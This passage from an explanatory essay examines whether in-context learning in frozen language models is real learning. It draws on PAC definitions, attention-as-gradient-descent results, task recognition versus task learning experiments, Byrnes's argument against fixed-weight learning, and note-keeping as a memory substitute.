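Lasting changes to a model's weights, however, can override newer evidence in the prompt. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives examples in which a prompt states that an invented person, "Cxx1h", lives in "Kjheergg" and then asks where Cxx1h lives. The base model answered "Kjheergg" with near certainty. A fine-tuned version, which had memorised a different city for Cxx1h, gave that city a probability of 64% and the one in the prompt only 16%. For another invented person,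 "Vzbiik", the fine-tuned model still followed the prompt. An empty slot avoids this problem because it holds no earlier value.

### A definition from learning theory

Learning theory has a precise definition, which de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, applied to language models. It is a variant of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A learner f sees examples of a task and then answers new questions x, whose correct answers are c(x). It has learned the task if, on a test set E,

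(1 / |E|) × Σ [f(x) ≠ c(x)] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The square bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the learner may get at most 10% of the answers wrong on at least 95% of test sets. De Wynter requires this to hold even if the test questions come from a different distribution than the examples.

This definition does not restrict where a learner stores what it has seen. A frozen model together with the examples in its prompt can therefore count as f, and de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is, mathematically, a form of learning. Finding out whether a particular model stays within the error bound still requires experiments.

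De Wynter tested four models, including GPT-4o, on nine tasks with up to 100 examples in the prompt. The tasks used arbitrary symbols as far as possible, so the models had to rely on the examples. They included checking whether a string contains an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a path leads through a maze. Because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%.

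The best average score was 94%, for finding a fixed pattern in a longer string, compared with 61% for reversed strings and 16% for calculating the balance of a vending machine. Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but approached its normal level with more examples, which is good evidence that the models worked out the tasks from the examples. Accuracy fell as the test data became less like the examples, most steeply when the prompt asked for written reasoning. De Wynter therefore calls in-context learning a real but not robust form of learning.

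The second half of that verdict depends on a demanding standard, since PAC learning normally draws the examples and the test questions from the same distribution. De Wynter also trained conventional methods, such as decision trees, on some of the tasks, and they too got worse on shifted data, except on the task of counting zeros. A standard that disqualifies language models for this would also disqualify these methods. The conventional methods beat the language models' best average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter compared them, but they had 2,000 training examples and the language models had at most 100. De Wynter did not test reasoning models, but expects them to do better without overcoming all of these weaknesses.

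The definition suits rules better than single facts. A model that has picked up a rule for reversing strings can apply it to new strings, whereas `blick = 7` gives it only one value to report. The definition applies here only if the task is taken to be "report the value of any assigned name", and the model learned that task in training.

### Attention as gradient descent

Another argument for calling it learning is that attention can carry out gradient descent, the calculation that trains neural networks by repeatedly changing their weights in the direction that reduces their errors. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) summarises several studies showing that a single attention layer, with suitable weights, can perform this calculation on the examples in a prompt.

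The simplest case is easy to check. Suppose that a prompt contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to fit a line y = wx. If w starts at 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new x is

wx = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

An attention head without softmax computes the same sum if it uses x as its query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, w becomes 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3, while the correct answer is 6. A second layer can take another step, which raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the fitted line exists only in its activations.

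The same formula covers the "blick" prompt. Let (1, 0) stand for "blick" and (0, 1) for "dorf", with values 7 and 3 and a step size of 1. One step gives w = (7, 3), and the prediction for "blick" is 7 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 7. Looking up a name is a special case of gradient descent in which the inputs are at right angles, so they don't interfere. *Nested Learning* makes a related connection between in-context learning and associative memory, which returns a stored value when given the matching key.

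If the same sum describes both fitting a line and looking up a number, calling that sum gradient descent doesn't settle whether a lookup counts as learning.

The results also come mainly from simple settings, such as linear regression, and even there researchers dispute which method transformers use. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) mentions a rival claim that transformers must be using second-order methods, which also take account of the curvature of the error. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) noted that the evidence was largely theoretical and lacked solid experimental support in actual language models.

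### Recognising a task or learning it

A model could benefit from examples without learning anything new from them, if they only help it identify which known task to perform. Examples work this way in the Bayesian account by Xie and colleagues. Using a PAC framework, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that a frozen model can efficiently pick up a task from a prompt if its training data were a mixture of hidden tasks. They similarly concluded that this is more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it. Their conclusion applies to models whose training fits the mixture assumption.

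An experiment by Min and colleagues in 2022 seemed to support this view, because giving the examples random labels hardly reduced accuracy. Kossen and colleagues repeated it with more examples and measured the probabilities that models assigned to the correct labels. Random labels made Llama 2 70B's predictions worse on all nine tasks. On film reviews, the model assigned the right answer about 1.7 times as much probability when the examples had correct labels as when they had random ones.

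They then tried a task that no model could have seen in training. The models were given labelled examples of private messages that two of the researchers had sent each other, and had to work out who had written a new one. All but one of the models did better than chance. They presumably knew a good deal about writing styles already, but the link between each style and its author was new. The prompt had stated the link between "blick" and 7, but here the models had to infer the link from many messages.

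Kossen and colleagues also found that the models differed from an ideal learner in two ways. First, when the labels were swapped, so that good reviews were "negative", the models did better than chance but remained less certain than with normal labels, and more examples didn't close the gap. With the arbitrary labels A and B, either assignment was about equally easy. Second, when the labels switched meaning halfway through the prompt, the later examples had more influence than the earlier ones. This would help with a variable whose value changes, since after `blick = 7; blick = 3` only the later line counts.

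### From ordinary addition to altered addition

Lin and Lee explain how one model can both recognise and learn tasks. In their mathematical model, training data contain groups of similar tasks, each with a typical solution. Examples in a prompt change how probable each group is and move each group's solution towards the one that fits the examples. Lin and Lee call the process task retrieval when the change in probabilities dominates and task learning when the change in solutions does.

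Suppose that the tasks are lines, and training contained one group with slopes near 1 and another with slopes near −1. The examples in the prompt have a slope of 1.5. In a simplified case where every x is 1 or −1, the solution of the first group moves to

w = (1 + kδ × 1.5) / (1 + kδ)

after k examples. Here δ is the variance of the slopes within a group divided by the variance of the noise. Let δ be 0.1, with a noise variance of 1 and equally common groups. After only two examples, the first group has more than 99% of the probability, but its slope has moved only from 1 to 1.08. After 100 examples it is 1.45. The model recognises the nearest familiar task almost at once and takes much longer to learn the actual one.

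GPT-4 showed this pattern when Lin and Lee gave it altered addition. Each example added 1 to the correct sum, as in `73(?)80=154`. The table gives the share of answers that followed each rule:

| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary sum | Sum plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 64% | 2% |
| 2 | 66% | 4% |
| 4 | 51% | 40% |
| 8 | 21% | 76% |
| 16 | 15% | 83% |

The first examples made GPT-4 more likely to add normally, although they all contradicted ordinary addition. They led the model to treat the problem as arithmetic, and only later examples led it to use the changed rule. Worked examples in which `print` gives the other variable's value would probably produce the same pattern. Asked to print "blick", a model might answer with its actual value, 7, after two such examples and with the other variable's value, 3, after sixteen.

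It is still uncertain how much GPT-4 learned. "Add the numbers, then add 1" combines two operations that it could already do well, so it may have used a less common stored rule instead of forming a new one. Lin and Lee's mathematics allows both descriptions, since it treats both effects as part of a single Bayesian calculation. Under this calculation, a task that had zero probability after training could never be learned.

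### Separate heads for each

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities in different attention heads. They defined task recognition as identifying the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and task learning as choosing the right one for a given text. They scored each head by how strongly its output pointed towards the possible labels, and by how much it favoured the correct label over the others.

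The researchers then switched off the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama 3 8B. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the possible labels, right or wrong, fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy dropped by about 30%. The researchers also scrambled the letters in the example texts, so that the examples no longer showed which texts got which label. Removing the learning heads then made little difference, but removing the recognition heads still made the results much worse.

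This is good evidence for two separable functions, but it doesn't justify calling the second "task learning". The heads that make a model label a friendly review "positive" may rely on what the model learned about reviews in training, rather than on a link learned from the prompt.

Induction heads mostly belonged to the recognition side. In these prompts, every label follows a colon, so a head that copies whatever came after earlier colons will promote all the labels. In the "blick" prompt, a head that matches the name will promote 7 over 3. So the same kind of head could count as recognising in one format and as choosing the right answer in another.

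### Beyond the training tasks

A stricter test is whether a model can handle tasks outside the range it was trained on. Goddard and colleagues trained small transformers on linear functions with ten inputs. Each function corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training functions all lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was small, the models failed on directions outside it. Once it reached about 120 degrees, they did equally well on every direction, including those almost opposite the centre of the training range.

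An ideal Bayesian learner that took the training range as its prior would fail here, because it gives every direction outside the range a probability of zero. The transformers did better because they had not fitted the training distribution exactly. This counts against the claim that a frozen model can only choose among tasks from its training. However, the test tasks went only modestly beyond the training range. In ten dimensions, a range of 120 degrees covers about 94% of all directions, and every test task was still a linear function.

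New tasks can also be new combinations of steps that a model saw in training. If a task consists of T steps with D options each, there are Dᵀ possible tasks, so 5 steps with 10 options each give 100,000. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) proves that training on a number of tasks roughly proportional to D can be enough to handle all of them, and shows transformers doing something similar when they write out their steps. Similarly, Todd and colleagues' model solved equations for groups it had never seen by using rules that hold in every group.

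### Byrnes's argument against

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that fixed weights rule out the most important kind of learning. His examples of real learners are the human brain and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. Such systems change their own parameters as they go. They build new skills on earlier ones and discover things that nobody has shown them. His argument that a frozen language model can't do the same runs roughly as follows:

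1. While a frozen model works, only its activations change.
2. It can therefore use only those hypotheses that its fixed weights can express in activations, during a single pass through its layers for each token.
3. An expert's way of thinking may be the result of millions of parameter changes, each of which depends on earlier ones. The only practical way to find out where they lead is to carry them out.
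4. If a new field requires such a change, the right hypothesis may lie far outside what the model can represent, and more text in the prompt won't help.

Byrnes distinguishes between keeping track of information and building new knowledge. The value of "blick" is information to keep track of, so he can accept all the experimental findings on binding. He also accepts that activations can imitate a few steps of weight updates. His test case is a textbook on a science wildly different from anything in the training data. He predicts that a model with the whole book in its prompt could not understand the field, criticise it or develop it further.

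The third step is convincing if the aim is to reproduce another system's learning process, but a model may not need to do that. Students who read a textbook don't have to repeat the discoveries it describes, and a model might also reach a similar ability by a different and shorter route. Byrnes could answer that a student's brain changes a great deal while reading. That is true, but it doesn't establish how much change is needed to gain the ability.

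The second step is weaker when a model can write. Its notes become part of the prompt for the next pass, so it can build up a result over thousands of passes. A computer's processor also stays the same while it runs new programs. De Wynter cites proofs that transformers can, under certain assumptions, compute anything a computer can, but the proofs assume unlimited resources and don't show that training will produce suitable weights. Byrnes believes that even 10,000 passes with written reasoning would make no difference to his argument. This is a prediction about real models, so a proof of what is possible in principle can't confirm or refute it.

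Some experiments fit his view. Lepori and colleagues found that models represented a grid of words from a prompt but had trouble using it, even though the grid was far simpler than a science. GPT-6.1-Terra later did much better on a similar task, but only after many demonstrations.

### Do new proofs refute it?

AI's recent results in mathematics are the most obvious challenge to Byrnes's pessimism. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reported in August 2026 that a research version of Anthropic's Claude had made significant progress on the distribution of prime numbers. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus.

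These results are new, so the models did more than retrieve stored answers, and it is hard to maintain that language models can only repeat or slightly rearrange their training data. Byrnes's argument still holds in a narrower form, because the models had learned an enormous amount of mathematics in training, and even a proof with a new central idea can rest on concepts already in the weights. A model given a wholly new field in a prompt would not have those concepts to rely on.

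We also can't tell from a proof how much of the work was done with fixed weights. If the system trained on its own attempts before it succeeded, some of the learning was the kind Byrnes has in mind. If the weights stayed the same from the first attempt to the finished proof, the model must have built the new idea in its activations and its written work, which would count more strongly against his view.

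### Notes instead of new weights

Others think the question matters little in practice, because a model can write down what it needs to remember. After each task, it could save a few short reminders to keep always in its prompt, and longer documents to look up when needed. Suppose a model can read a million tokens at once and reserves half of them for the current task. If it adds 10,000 tokens of reminders a day, it has room for 50 days of them, or more if it shortens old ones. Its successor could then take over the notes.

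Keeping notes works for facts like `blick = 7`. A note makes the binding last, and later notes can refer to it, so the model and its notebook together meet two criteria that the prompt alone does not. Whether we say that the model has learned or that the model with its notebook has learned is only a difference in wording.

Skills are harder to write down. Byrnes objects that no collection of notes could give a 15-year-old what 20 years of work in a profession would. The comparison somewhat understates what a model could gain from notes, because a person reads slowly and can keep only a few items in mind at once, while a model can take in several books together. But it's still uncertain whether notes can convey skills, because a model has to predict what information a later copy of itself will lack, and that copy has to apply the notes at the right moment. A model can represent something from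 its prompt without being able to use it, which suggests that storing information is easier than using it.

### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Some of these disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on what happens inside the model:

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Is a binding that disappears with the prompt learned? | Words | Saying whether learning must last |
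| Is choosing among known tasks a form of learning? | Words | Separate names for recognising and acquiring a task |
| Did GPT-4 form a new rule for altered addition or select a stored one? | Partly words, partly fact | Tracing the computation, and a definition of "stored" |
| Do large models fit examples by gradient descent? | Fact | Interventions on the activations that would represent the fitted solution |
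| Can a frozen model master a new field from its prompt? | Fact | A field that is absent from its training |

The last question is the most important for Byrnes's argument. Researchers could study it by training a model on data that excludes one branch of mathematics, including its applications and vocabulary in other fields. One copy of the model would then get a textbook on that branch in its prompt, with its weights fixed and plenty of room for notes. Another copy would train on the same textbook and on exercises based on it. Both would have to solve problems that combine several of the new concepts, and then introduce a useful concept that the book doesn't contain.

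If the frozen copy could only repeat definitions and imitate worked examples, while the other solved the harder problems, the result would support Byrnes. If both did equally well, fixed weights would be less of an obstacle than he thinks, at least for a field of that size. If both failed, the textbook or the model might simply be inadequate, and the comparison would provide little evidence about fixed weights. The choice of field also matters, because a branch of mathematics shares its logic and many of its methods with other branches. Success would show that the model can acquire new concepts from a prompt, but it could still have relied on general ways of reasoning it learned in training, as a human student does.
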